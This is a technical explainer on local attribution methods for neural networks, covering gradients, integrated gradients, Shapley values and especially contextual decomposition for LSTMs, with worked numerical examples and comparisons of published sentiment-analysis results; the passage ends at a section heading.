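# Local attribution in neural networks, from contextual decomposition to attention-based models

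## What local attribution measures, and in which networks

Local attribution is a family of methods for explaining single outputs of a trained neural network. A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph or the vectors that represent the words of a sentence, and computes an output through many steps of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, are learned from examples. If a network labels a restaurant review "negative", a local attribution method gives each word in the review an attribution score, which is above zero if the word pushed the network towards "negative", below zero if it pushed the other way, and close to zero if it had little effect. Papers also call this score relevance, contribution or importance, and Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) use all these terms interchangeably in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based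 XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*.

Such scores can help catch a network that reaches its answers in odd ways. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) scored the words in questions for a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. They found that the name "charles" pushed the network towards the answer type "yes or no".

A local explanation covers one decision on one input, and may not hold for others. For example, the word "cold" can count against the soup in one review and in favour of the beer in another. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) uses the term "global explanation" for one that should hold for all or most inputs, and gives the example of a ranking formula that tends to favour short documents.

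Every attribution score has a source, the part that receives credit, and a target, the quantity it receives credit for. The usual target is a logit, the network's raw score for one class or one token (a word or a piece of a word). A final function, the softmax, turns the logits z into probabilities: pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ). All classes share the denominator, so one class's probability can rise merely because another class's logit fell, which is a good reason to explain the logit instead.

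The target can be an activation, meaning any intermediate value the network computes, instead of the network's output, and the source can be an internal part instead of its input. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) separates input attribution from model component attribution. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes model component attribution as covering both how much each internal part contributed and which part feeds which.

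### Five scores for one small function

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₁·x₂ has the value 2 + 6 = 8 at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3. The 2 comes from x₁ alone, while the 6 comes from an interaction between the two inputs and would be zero if either input were zero.

The **gradient** is the slope of the output along each input. Here ∂f/∂x₁ = 1 + x₂ = 4 and ∂f/∂x₂ = x₁ = 2. It predicts what a tiny change in an input would do, which is a different matter from what the input has contributed. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments whose value in ten years is 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, favour the second investment for the next dollar. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, then $105,000 of the final capital came from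 the first and only $10,000 from the second. (Confusingly, they call the slope a "local" attribution and the product a "global" one. In the more common usage both are local, since both concern a single input.)

Those dollar figures are **gradient times input**, xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ. For the small function, it gives 2·4 = 8 and 3·2 = 6. It can miss an input's contribution where the gradient is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give the example of 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x receives no credit, even though it alone produced the output.

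**Leave-one-out**, or occlusion, replaces one input with a neutral value and records the drop in the output. With zero as the neutral value, removing x₁ lowers f from 8 to 0, so x₁ scores 8, and removing x₂ lowers f from 8 to 2, so x₂ scores 6. The method runs the network again for every input or group of inputs, so it is slow on large images.

**Integrated gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the slope over a straight path instead of reading it at the end point. The path runs from a neutral input x′, the baseline, to the actual input x:

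IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

From (0, 0) to (2, 3), the slope along x₁ is 1 + 3α, which averages 2.5, so the score for x₁ is 2·2.5 = 5. The slope along x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so its score is 3·1 = 3. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path usually approximates the integral.

The **Shapley value** comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint cost among the players who incurred it. Switch the inputs on one at a time, note how much each adds to the output when its turn comes, and average over all possible orders. As a formula, with n inputs and v(S) for the output when only the inputs in the set S are on:

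φᵢ = Σ over S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

If x₁ goes first, it adds 2, and x₂ then adds 6. If x₂ goes first, it adds nothing, and x₁ then adds 8. The average is 5 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. An exact calculation is infeasible for most networks. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and so 10,000! orders.

The table sets these results beside those for a second function, in which x₁ enters the product squared.

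| Score | x₁ + x₁·x₂: x₁ | x₂ | Sum | x₁ + x₁²·x₂: x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 6 | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| Gradient times input | 8 | 6 | 14 | 26 | 12 | 38 |
| Leave-one-out | 8 | 6 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| Integrated gradients | 5 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Actual output | | | 8 | | | 14 |

All of these rows are correct. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, explain such differences by writing the output as a sum of independent effects, each from a single input, and interaction effects. Leave-one-out assigns the whole interaction to every input involved, so it counts the 6 in the first function twice. The Shapley value splits an interaction equally. Integrated gradients splits it in proportion to the exponents, so it agrees with the Shapley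 value on x₁·x₂ but not on x₁²·x₂, where it gives x₁ two thirds of the 12.

Deng and colleagues hold that a fair method should divide the whole effect of each interaction among only the inputs involved. This is an objection to leave-one-out but not to the other two divisions, which can differ considerably. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

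A better formula would not remove this difficulty. To predict every possible removal in the first function, the scores would have to be 8 for x₁ and 6 for x₂ and also sum to 8 for the pair, but 8 and 6 sum to 14. Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this result for the methods they compared. The scores of every subset of inputs sum to the effect of removing that subset only if the network behaves linearly, and in that case all the methods give the same scores.

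### Conservation and the baseline

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value are the only entries in the table whose scores sum to the quantity being explained, a property called conservation. For methods with a baseline, this means Σᵢ aᵢ = f(x) − f(x′), where aᵢ is the score of input i. Conservation is also called completeness, efficiency or summation-to-delta, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call a closely related property local accuracy. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), conservation is appealing because it gives meaning to a score's size and sign. For example, if the scores sum to 8, an input with a score of 5 accounts for 5 of that 8.

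Conservation is also easy to satisfy. An absurd method that gave x₁ nothing and x₂ all 8 would still conserve perfectly. Methods presented as conserving are also not always exact. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output score backwards through the network by fixed rules, is meant to conserve the logit itself. But constants inside the network receive part of the score, so the input scores sum to the logit exactly only if all those constants are zero, as Arras and colleagues note.

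The baseline stands for the absence of an input, and the scores depend on it. For the first function, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) reduces the total to be attributed from 8 to 6. Under both integrated gradients and the Shapley value, the two inputs' scores change from 5 and 3 to 3 and 3, although the function and the input values have not changed.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and produces a near-zero output. For object recognition they use a black image, and for text they use vectors of zeros. The zero vectors don't correspond to any actual sentence, but Sundararajan and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

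The choice of baseline can also reflect what the person asking wants to know. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) considers a loan applicant rejected by a model. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age receives no credit, and the explanation focuses on things the applicant could change.

Instead of using one fixed baseline, a method can average over many. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to fill in the absent inputs: draw them at random, draw them from cases that resemble the input in the parts still present, or draw them from a causal model of the data. The second sounds the most natural, but it can give credit to a variable that the function does not use. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the function y² and a dataset in which x = 5 occurs only together with y = 5. Knowing that x = 5 then reveals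 y, so x receives half the credit.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only the Shapley value satisfies a short list of reasonable requirements. Sundararajan and Najmi object that this uniqueness holds only after someone has decided what it means for a feature to be "absent", and different definitions give very different scores.

### Why sums split and products do not

The methods so far treat the network as one function. Others, including LRP, work through it one operation at a time, and their attributions depend on how each operation treats a sum. The clearest example is contextual decomposition, which *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced. It writes every activation as β + γ, where β is the part due to a chosen source and γ is everything else.

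A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a constant bias vector b. The multiplication preserves the split exactly: W(β + γ) = Wβ + Wγ. The bias belongs to neither part, so Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, have to divide it between the two by a convention. If networks consisted only of linear layers, attribution would be nearly trivial but of little use, because a stack of such layers collapses into a single one, as *Mad Max* (2018) points out, and could compute only a weighted sum.

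Networks therefore put nonlinear functions between the linear layers. The most common is the ReLU, max(0, z), which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the source supplies 3 and the rest of the input supplies −2, the output is max(0, 1) = 1. The source alone would produce an output of 3, but adding it after the −2 raises the output only from 0 to 1. Its contribution could be counted as 3, 1 or something in between, and the ReLU's definition does not determine which.

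Products cause the same trouble in a more visible form. Multiply two activations that each have a β and a γ, and four terms result:

(β₁ + γ₁)(β₂ + γ₂) = β₁β₂ + β₁γ₂ + γ₁β₂ + γ₁γ₂

The first term belongs to the source and the last to the rest. The middle two need both, like x₁·x₂ above.

### The operations of three architectures

**Convolutional networks** process images. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A 2-by-2 kernel on a 3-by-3 image has four positions and gives a 2-by-2 output. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) shows how to rewrite a convolution as one matrix multiplication, so attribution can treat it like any other linear layer. The nonlinear steps are the ReLU and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. A pixel can matter to max-pooling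 by having the largest value, or by having a value close to the largest.

**LSTMs** (long short-term memory networks) read a sequence one word at a time and carry two vectors along, a cell state c that serves as memory and an output state h. At step t the network computes three gates from the current word's vector xₜ and the previous output state: the forget gate fₜ, the input gate iₜ and the output gate oₜ. Each has the form σ(W·xₜ + V·hₜ₋₁ + b) with its own weights, where the sigmoid σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A fourth vector gₜ, the candidate for storage, has the same form with tanh, which squeezes into the range from −1 to 1. Then, with ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry,

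cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate sets how much old memory the network keeps, and the input gate sets how much new information it adds. These two gates and the output gate all act by multiplication, and both factors in each product depend on the words read so far. By the end of a sentence, information from an early word has passed through many of these products.

**Transformers** are the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). They hold one vector per token and update all of these vectors at each layer. Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head uses linear maps to compute three new vectors from each token's vector: a query q, a key k and a value v. It scores the match between token i's query and token j's key as sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the dimension of the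 query and key vectors. A softmax over j converts the scores into attention weights αᵢⱼ that sum to 1, and the head's output for token i is Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. A layer runs several heads in parallel.

An input can thus affect the output through the values and through the attention weights that multiply them. The effect through the weights is hard to decompose. The match is already a product, and the softmax couples all the tokens, since a higher weight for one means lower weights for the others. Even when every match is zero, the softmax produces equal, positive weights, which cannot be attributed to any token's match.

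After attention comes a feed-forward network, which treats each token separately with linear layers and a nonlinear function between them. In the gated version common in current models it contains one more product. Skip connections run around both blocks, so that each block adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) writes a layer as

X_mid = X + Attention(LN(X))

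X_new = X_mid + FeedForward(LN(X_mid))

Here LN is layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Subtracting the mean is linear, but the division is not, because the divisor depends on the whole vector. For example, without the learned scale and shift, LN maps (1, 3) to (−1, 1). It also maps (1, 3) + (1, 3) = (2, 6) to (−1, 1), whereas normalizing the two parts separately and adding the results gives (−2, 2).

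Skip connections are plain additions, which makes it much easier to attribute a logit to the network's components. A token's final vector is the sum of its starting vector and everything the heads and feed-forward blocks have added to it. A last normalization rescales this vector, and a logit is a weighted sum of the rescaled entries. Apart from the rescaling, the logit splits into one share per component. It can't be split this way by input token, because what a head or feed-forward block adds in the later layers already depends on many tokens.

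## Splitting an LSTM's state between a phrase and everything else

Contextual decomposition (CD) began as a method for LSTMs that judge whether a review is positive or negative. The user picks a word or phrase as the source, and CD splits both of the network's running vectors, the cell state c and the output state h, after every word:

cₜ = βᶜₜ + γᶜₜ

hₜ = βₜ + γₜ

As before, β is the part due solely to the phrase, and γ is everything else, including any contribution the phrase makes jointly with other words. All of these vectors start at zero. After the last word, at step T, the network computes its logits as W·h_T, which equal W·β_T + W·γ_T. The phrase's score is W·β_T.

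The hard part is carrying the split through the gates, which first squash a sum of inputs and then multiply the results together.

### Cell decomposition

An earlier method, cell decomposition, left the gates whole. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, applied the memory update cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ over and over, which turns the final cell state into a sum with one term per word:

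c_T = e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T, where eⱼ = (f_T ⊙ … ⊙ fⱼ₊₁) ⊙ iⱼ ⊙ gⱼ

So eⱼ is what the network stored when it read word j, scaled by every forget gate after that. The sum still has to pass through a tanh, because h_T = o_T ⊙ tanh(c_T). Murdoch and Szlam added the terms in reading order and credited each word with the change it made to the tanh:

score of word j = W·(o_T ⊙ [tanh(e₁ + … + eⱼ) − tanh(e₁ + … + eⱼ₋₁)])

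These scores sum to the logit, because everything but the last tanh cancels.

To test the scores, Murdoch and Szlam used them to build a much simpler classifier. They collected strings of one to five words in which every word had a high score, and ranked the strings by how much they favoured one class over the other on average. The classifier searched a new review for these strings in order of rank and returned the class of the first one it found. It was right on 86.5% of Yelp reviews, against 95.3% for the LSTM. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from movie reviews, it reached 76.2%, against 87.3% for the LSTM. Rules built from gradients reached 65.0% on Yelp and 68.0% on SST. A variant that ignored the forget gates reached 81.2% on Yelp and 77.4% on SST, so keeping track of forgetting helped with the long Yelp reviews but not with SST's single sentences.

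The simple classifier had "gets the job done" as one of its positive rules, so it misclassified the sentence "Still, it gets the job done — a sleepy afternoon rental", which the LSTM classified correctly.

Cell decomposition can't show how the LSTM did so, because it has no way to separate a word from its context. The gate iⱼ and the candidate gⱼ depend on the previous output state, which depends on all the earlier words. In "not good", any effect that "not" has on how the network stores "good" is counted in the score for "good".

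### Sharing out a tanh or a sigmoid

To separate such influences, Murdoch and colleagues opened up the gates. The input gate, for example, is σ(W·xₜ + V·hₜ₋₁ + b). With the previous output state already split, it has four inputs: the current word, the phrase's part of the past, the rest of the past, and the bias. Murdoch and colleagues wanted to write the gate as a sum of four shares, one for each input, and called this step linearization. The same problem arises with tanh:

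tanh(y₁ + … + y_N) = L(y₁) + … + L(y_N)

Cell decomposition divided a nonlinear function's output among its inputs by adding the inputs in reading order and assigning each one the resulting change in output. But the four inputs to a gate arrive together, so they have no natural order, and the order affects how much each one receives. For example, a tanh with the inputs 1 and −0.5 outputs tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.462. If 1 is added first, it receives tanh(1) ≈ 0.762, and −0.5 receives the change from 0.762 to 0.462, which is about −0.30. If −0.5 is added first, it receives tanh(−0.5) ≈ −0.462, and 1 receives the change from −0.462 to 0.462, which is about 0.924.

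CD takes the average over all orders. For two inputs,

L(y₁) = ½·[tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½·[tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

In the example, 1 receives about 0.843 and −0.5 receives about −0.381, which sum to 0.462. As Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) point out in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, this is the Shapley value again, but applied to a single activation instead of the whole network. This takes little computation because four inputs have only 24 orders, whereas the words of a 20-word sentence have more than 10¹⁸.

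Since σ(0) = 0.5, a sigmoid gate with no input is half open, so splitting the sigmoid also requires choosing where to assign that 0.5, which comes from none of the inputs. A copy of Murdoch's code in *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), a public code repository from INK Lab @ USC, assigns it to the bias, which receives all of σ(b).

The bias also goes first in every order, because Murdoch and colleagues found that this improved their results. Jumelet and colleagues object that this favours the bias, whose share no longer depends on the size of the other inputs. Suppose a tanh receives 1 from a bias and 1 from a word. With the bias first, the bias is credited with 0.762 of the output and the word with 0.202. Averaging over both orders would give each 0.482. Using the full set of orders in their own LSTM study changed Jumelet and colleagues' numbers but not their conclusions.

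### Sorting the products

Each gate is now a sum of shares, grouped by whether they come from the phrase (P), the rest of the sentence (R) or the bias (B). The forget gate becomes f = fᴾ + fᴿ + fᴮ, and the input gate i and the candidate g split in the same way. The current word counts towards P if it belongs to the phrase and towards R if it doesn't.

Multiplying out the memory update f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ g gives 15 products: six from the forget gate and the old memory, and nine from the input gate and the candidate. Five of them go to β:

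βᶜₜ = fᴾ ⊙ βᶜₜ₋₁ + fᴮ ⊙ βᶜₜ₋₁ + iᴾ ⊙ gᴾ + iᴾ ⊙ gᴮ + iᴮ ⊙ gᴾ

The other ten go to γ. Any product that involves the rest of the sentence is among them, even if its other factor comes from the phrase. A product of the phrase and a bias counts as the phrase's own, which makes sense because the bias is the same for every sentence. The product of two biases, iᴮ ⊙ gᴮ, would be there without the phrase and goes to γ. (The INK Lab copy of the code gives it to β whenever the current word belongs to the phrase.)

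A network with a single memory cell illustrates the split. Suppose the old memory is 0.2, the sum of βᶜ = 0.8 and γᶜ = −0.6, and the forget gate is 0.9, of which 0.1 comes from the phrase, 0.2 from the rest and 0.6 from the bias. The retained memory is 0.9·0.2 = 0.18. This splits into (0.1 + 0.6)·0.8 = 0.56 for β and 0.2·0.8 + 0.9·(−0.6) = −0.38 for γ. The table shows the new information, with an input gate of 0.8 and a candidate of 0.4.

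| | gᴾ = 0.6 | gᴿ = −0.3 | gᴮ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iᴾ = 0.2 | 0.12, to β | −0.06, to γ | 0.02, to β |
| iᴿ = 0.1 | 0.06, to γ | −0.03, to γ | 0.01, to γ |
| iᴮ = 0.5 | 0.30, to β | −0.15, to γ | 0.05, to γ |

The β entries sum to 0.44 and the γ entries to −0.12. This gives βᶜ = 0.56 + 0.44 = 1 and γᶜ = −0.38 − 0.12 = −0.5, so the new memory is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The last step is the output state, hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ). CD shares out the tanh as before but leaves the output gate whole:

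βₜ = oₜ ⊙ L(βᶜₜ)

γₜ = oₜ ⊙ L(γᶜₜ)

In the example, the inputs to the tanh are 1 and −0.5, so their shares are 0.843 and −0.381. With an output gate of 0.5, β is about 0.42, γ about −0.19, and h about 0.23. Murdoch and colleagues could have split the output gate like the forget gate, but found this did not improve the results.

The recursion continues after the phrase has ended. If a later word makes the network forget what the phrase put into memory, fᴿ is negative, and the loss fᴿ ⊙ βᶜ goes to γ, so it counts against the rest of the sentence instead of reducing the phrase's contribution. Jumelet and colleagues sort the 15 products differently, moving some of the mixed ones to β.

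CD runs through the whole sentence once for every phrase it scores, so the work of scoring every word grows with the square of the sentence's length.

β is also not quite free of context, in spite of its definition. Jin, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, note that the formula for L(β) contains γ, so a phrase's score depends on all the other words in the sentence. In the example, the input 1 received 0.843 because γᶜ was −0.5. With γᶜ = 0 it would have received 0.762. The undivided output gate lets in more context, since it depends on every word read so far.

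### Interactions by subtraction

A phrase's CD score usually differs from the sum of its words' scores, and the difference measures how the words interact. For "not good",

interaction = score("not good") − score("not") − score("good")

If the three scores were −1.5, −0.5 and 2, the interaction would be −1.5 + 0.5 − 2 = −3. (These numbers are invented.)

When the network processes "good", its previous output state carries the effect of "not". If the source is "good" alone, that state belongs to the rest of the sentence, so every product of the two words goes to γ. The same happens if the source is "not" alone. If the source is "not good", both factors belong to the source and their product goes to β. The β for the whole phrase therefore includes products that the β for either word alone leaves out.

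Methods such as integrated gradients and cell decomposition score only single words. A phrase's score is then usually the sum of its words' scores, which makes every interaction between those words zero by construction. Leave-one-out can measure interactions because it can remove a whole phrase at once.

Jin and colleagues compare the subtraction with the definition of an interaction in cooperative game theory, which requires that the value of one player not depend on whether the other is present. CD doesn't meet this condition, because the score of "good" changes somewhat with the γ that "not" supplies. To address this, they average over many contexts drawn from a language model instead of using only the one in the sentence.

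### The sentiment tests

Murdoch and colleagues tested CD on two LSTMs, one for SST and one for Yelp. The SST network had 168 hidden units and classified 87.2% of sentences correctly, and the Yelp network classified 95.4% of reviews correctly. Transformers have since replaced such networks, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They were the first evidence for CD, and later tests followed the same pattern.

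The comparison included cell decomposition, integrated gradients, leave-one-out and gradient times input. After corresponding with the creators of integrated gradients, Murdoch and colleagues used a row of full stops as that method's baseline and divided the scores in each review by their standard deviation. Even so, the method produced unusable numbers for about 6% of the Yelp reviews, which they excluded.

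The first test compared each method's scores for single words with the coefficients of a logistic regression, which gives each word one fixed coefficient and ignores word order. The regression was 83.2% accurate on SST, not far below the LSTM. Murdoch and colleagues argued that when such a model is accurate, its coefficients are a sensible measure of how positive or negative each word is, so good scores for the LSTM should correlate with them. CD had the highest correlation on SST, at 0.758, just ahead of integrated gradients. On Yelp it reached 0.520, second to cell decomposition.

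**Dissenting phrases.** In "used to be my favorite", a negative phrase contains a strongly positive word. The other four methods rated "favorite" as neutral or negative, while CD rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Murdoch and colleagues searched the Yelp data for more phrases of up to five words that contain a dissenting part, meaning one whose sentiment strongly opposes that of the whole phrase. They identified these phrases with the linear model, this time with coefficients for short phrases too. The other methods gave positive and negative dissenting parts nearly the same distribution of scores, while CD's two distributions were clearly separate.

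Murdoch and colleagues ran a similar test with longer passages on SST, which has a human label for every phrase in a sentence's grammatical tree. They picked out phrases that made up one to two thirds of a review and had the opposite label to the whole review. In one example, the dissenting phrase praises the looks and acting of the actress Robin Tunney, but the review goes on to complain that her choices are increasingly hard to understand. They used a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions in a given direction, to measure how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones. It is 1 if every positive phrase scores above every negative one, and 0 if there is no gap in the right direction.

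| Method | Correlation with linear model, SST | Correlation with linear model, Yelp | Separation of dissenting phrases, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |

CD was the only method near the top in every column, while the rankings of the other methods varied widely between tests. Integrated gradients did well on single words in SST but gave negative scores to 87% of the positive dissenting phrases. Cell decomposition tended to score positive dissenting phrases lower than negative ones. Gradient times input did poorly on words but came second on phrases.

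The last test looked at interactions involving negation. Murdoch and colleagues searched SST for phrases of fewer than ten words that begin with a negation, using a list of 11 words such as "not", "never" and "lacks". Some negations make a negative phrase positive ("isn't a bad film") and others make a positive phrase negative ("isn't very interesting"). CD's interaction scores clearly separated the two kinds, and most were near the extremes of the range for all short phrases, so negation was an unusually strong interaction in the network. Leave-one-out scores for the two kinds overlapped around zero.

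Murdoch and colleagues also compared the β_T vectors, before converting them to scores, to find similar interactions. The nearest neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull" and "n't drag", and those of "not entertaining" included "not funny" and "not engaging". These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that the network handles different negations similarly.

### What agreement with a linear model shows

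The word test is weak because a method that ignored the LSTM and simply printed the linear model's coefficients would achieve a perfect correlation of 1. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) consider the test inadequate because the linear model doesn't account for word order and context, both of which the LSTM can use. They add that human phrase labels may also mislead, because the labels don't account for the rest of the sentence.

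*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) distinguishes predictive accuracy, which is how well a model captures the relationships in the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. Agreement with human labels depends on both. If CD gives a negative score to a phrase that people find positive, either CD has misdescribed the LSTM or the LSTM has learned the wrong sentiment for the phrase. The SST network misclassified about one sentence in eight, so a perfectly faithful method should sometimes disagree with the labels.

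The tests are still useful because all the methods explained the same networks, so differences in their results come from the methods. An accurate sentiment classifier very probably treats "favorite" as a positive word in most contexts, and a method whose scores are unrelated to that is suspect. The negation test also requires more than the word test, since single-word coefficients would give an interaction of zero for every phrase.

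The dissenting-phrase tests favour methods that define a contribution as what a word or phrase would mean by itself. Jin and colleagues give the example of "not interesting", where removing "interesting" makes the sentence less negative. Leave-one-out therefore gives "interesting" a negative score, which correctly describes the word's effect in this sentence. The tests count that score as an error because "interesting" is positive by itself. CD is designed to estimate a phrase's meaning by itself, so it has an advantage on these tests that has little to do with faithfulness.

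An even simpler way to measure the meaning of a phrase by itself is to give the network only the phrase and read its output. Jin and colleagues tried this when they repeated the correlation tests with their own LSTMs.

| Method | Words, SST | Phrases, SST | Words, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.649 | 0.490 | 0.694 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.623 | 0.473 | 0.745 |
| Phrase fed in alone | 0.680 | 0.559 | 0.791 |

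Feeding in the phrase alone beat CD in all three columns. CD also no longer had a large lead over leave-one-out on SST words. However, Jin and colleagues used a smaller, less accurate SST network, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

Jin and colleagues then built a network to expose the weakness of the simple method. They trained an LSTM on the usual sentences and also on isolated words with the labels reversed, so that it learned to classify "good" on its own as negative. It classified whole sentences as accurately as before. The simple method's correlation with the linear model fell to −0.38 for words, and its correlation with human labels fell to 0.09 for phrases. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that the simple method can mislead, and they are right about whole sentences. But its scores accurately described what this network did with isolated words. Correlation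 with outside labels can't distinguish a method that misdescribes a network from one that correctly describes something odd about it.

In *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, a dissertation that includes the CD work, Murdoch (2019) calls validation a recurring challenge, with each new method requiring a new way to evaluate it. One way to address this is to use a task where the right scores are known in advance. Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to read a sequence of numbers, pick out two marked by their position in the input vector, and either add them or subtract the second from the first. In the addition task, each number's score should rise in step with the number. In the subtraction task, the first number's score should rise with the number (a correlation of 1), while the second's should fall as the number rises (a correlation of −1).

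For addition, CD's scores were almost perfect, with correlations above 0.999. For subtraction, the average correlations over 50 trained networks were −0.26 for the first number and −0.50 for the second, and about half of the total score went to numbers that should have received none. Gradient times input, which had done very badly on sentiment words, had correlations of 0.98 and −0.99, and one version of LRP did equally well.

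Unlike addition, subtraction depends on the order of the numbers, so the network has to use its gates to keep track of which came first. CD therefore failed on the task that depended on gating, even though its derivation is meant to handle gates. Arras and colleagues suspect that the gates were saturated, meaning so close to 0 or 1 that further input barely changes them, and that dividing a saturated gate's value among its inputs is inaccurate.

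It's unclear how far this failure carries over to larger networks. A single hidden unit has only one set of gates for the whole computation, and CD's results varied widely among the 50 networks. Arras and colleagues found CD much more reliable on an LSTM trained for SST, where deleting the words CD scored highest reduced accuracy nearly as much as deleting the words leave-one-out scored highest.

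## Deciding who gets credit for interactions

At every step of contextual decomposition, β + γ equals the network's true activation, because γ is whatever β leaves out. Checking this sum can catch programming errors, but it can't distinguish a good split from a bad one, since even a rule that gave everything to β would pass. In the single-cell example above, the new memory of 0.5 was the sum of β = 1 and γ = −0.5. Moving any product from γ to β changes both parts but leaves the sum at 0.5.

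The meaning of a score therefore depends on the rule for products that involve both the phrase and the rest of the input. The function x₁ + x₁·x₂ at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 shows how much the rule matters. The interaction is again the score of the pair minus the sum of its members' scores.

| Rule for the product x₁·x₂ = 6 | x₁ | x₂ | Pair | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither input gets it alone (original CD) | 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
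| x₂ is a gate, and the gated content x₁ gets it | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Each input gets all of it (leave-one-out) | 8 | 6 | 8 | −6 |

The original CD rule recovers the interaction exactly. Leave-one-out gives the correct size but the wrong sign, because it counts the product once for each input but only once for the pair.

### Which products count as inside the phrase

Jumelet and colleagues needed a different rule because they wanted to know which earlier words lead a language model to choose a singular or plural verb. In "The boys near the car greet", the form of the verb depends only on "boys", but the words in between help determine, partly through the gates, when the network should use that information. The original rule assigns the resulting products to γ, and so discards information that came from the subject.

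Generalized contextual decomposition lets the user choose which products go to β. The main setting, called "inside", adds three to the original five:

- fᴿ ⊙ βᶜ, where the rest of the sentence acts on the forget gate and the phrase supplied the old memory;
- iᴿ ⊙ gᴾ, where the rest acts on the input gate and the phrase supplies the new content;
- iᴮ ⊙ gᴮ, the product of two biases, but only while the current word belongs to the phrase.

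The reverse products, fᴾ ⊙ γᶜ and iᴾ ⊙ gᴿ, stay in γ, so all the credit for a mixed product goes to the source of the content rather than the source of the gate value. Jumelet and colleagues took this idea from a version of LRP for LSTMs.

Two other settings separate the effect of the biases from that of the words. The first measures what the network predicts by default. It treats the biases and the network's initial state as the source and every word as part of the rest, so words matter only through the gates. The second measures what a phrase contributes without those defaults, by leaving out every product that contains a bias. With these settings, Jumelet and colleagues found that their network treated singular and masculine as defaults.

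Applied to the single-cell example, with the same split of the old memory, three of the rules give very different results:

| Products that go to β | β | γ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| "Inside" | 1.27 | −0.77 | 0.50 |
| "Inside", without any bias products | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The "inside" rule suits the question about verbs but is a poor choice for negation. If "not" changes how much of "good" the input gate lets through, the rule counts that effect in the scores for both "good" and "not good", so it cancels in the subtraction meant to reveal it.

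How each gate is divided among its inputs also matters. Jumelet and colleagues tested how often β alone, without bias products, favoured the right verb in simple singular sentences. It did so 7.7% of the time with the bias first in every order, as in the original method, and 69.7% of the time with all orders, although both decompositions sum to the true activation.

### Importance without a particular context

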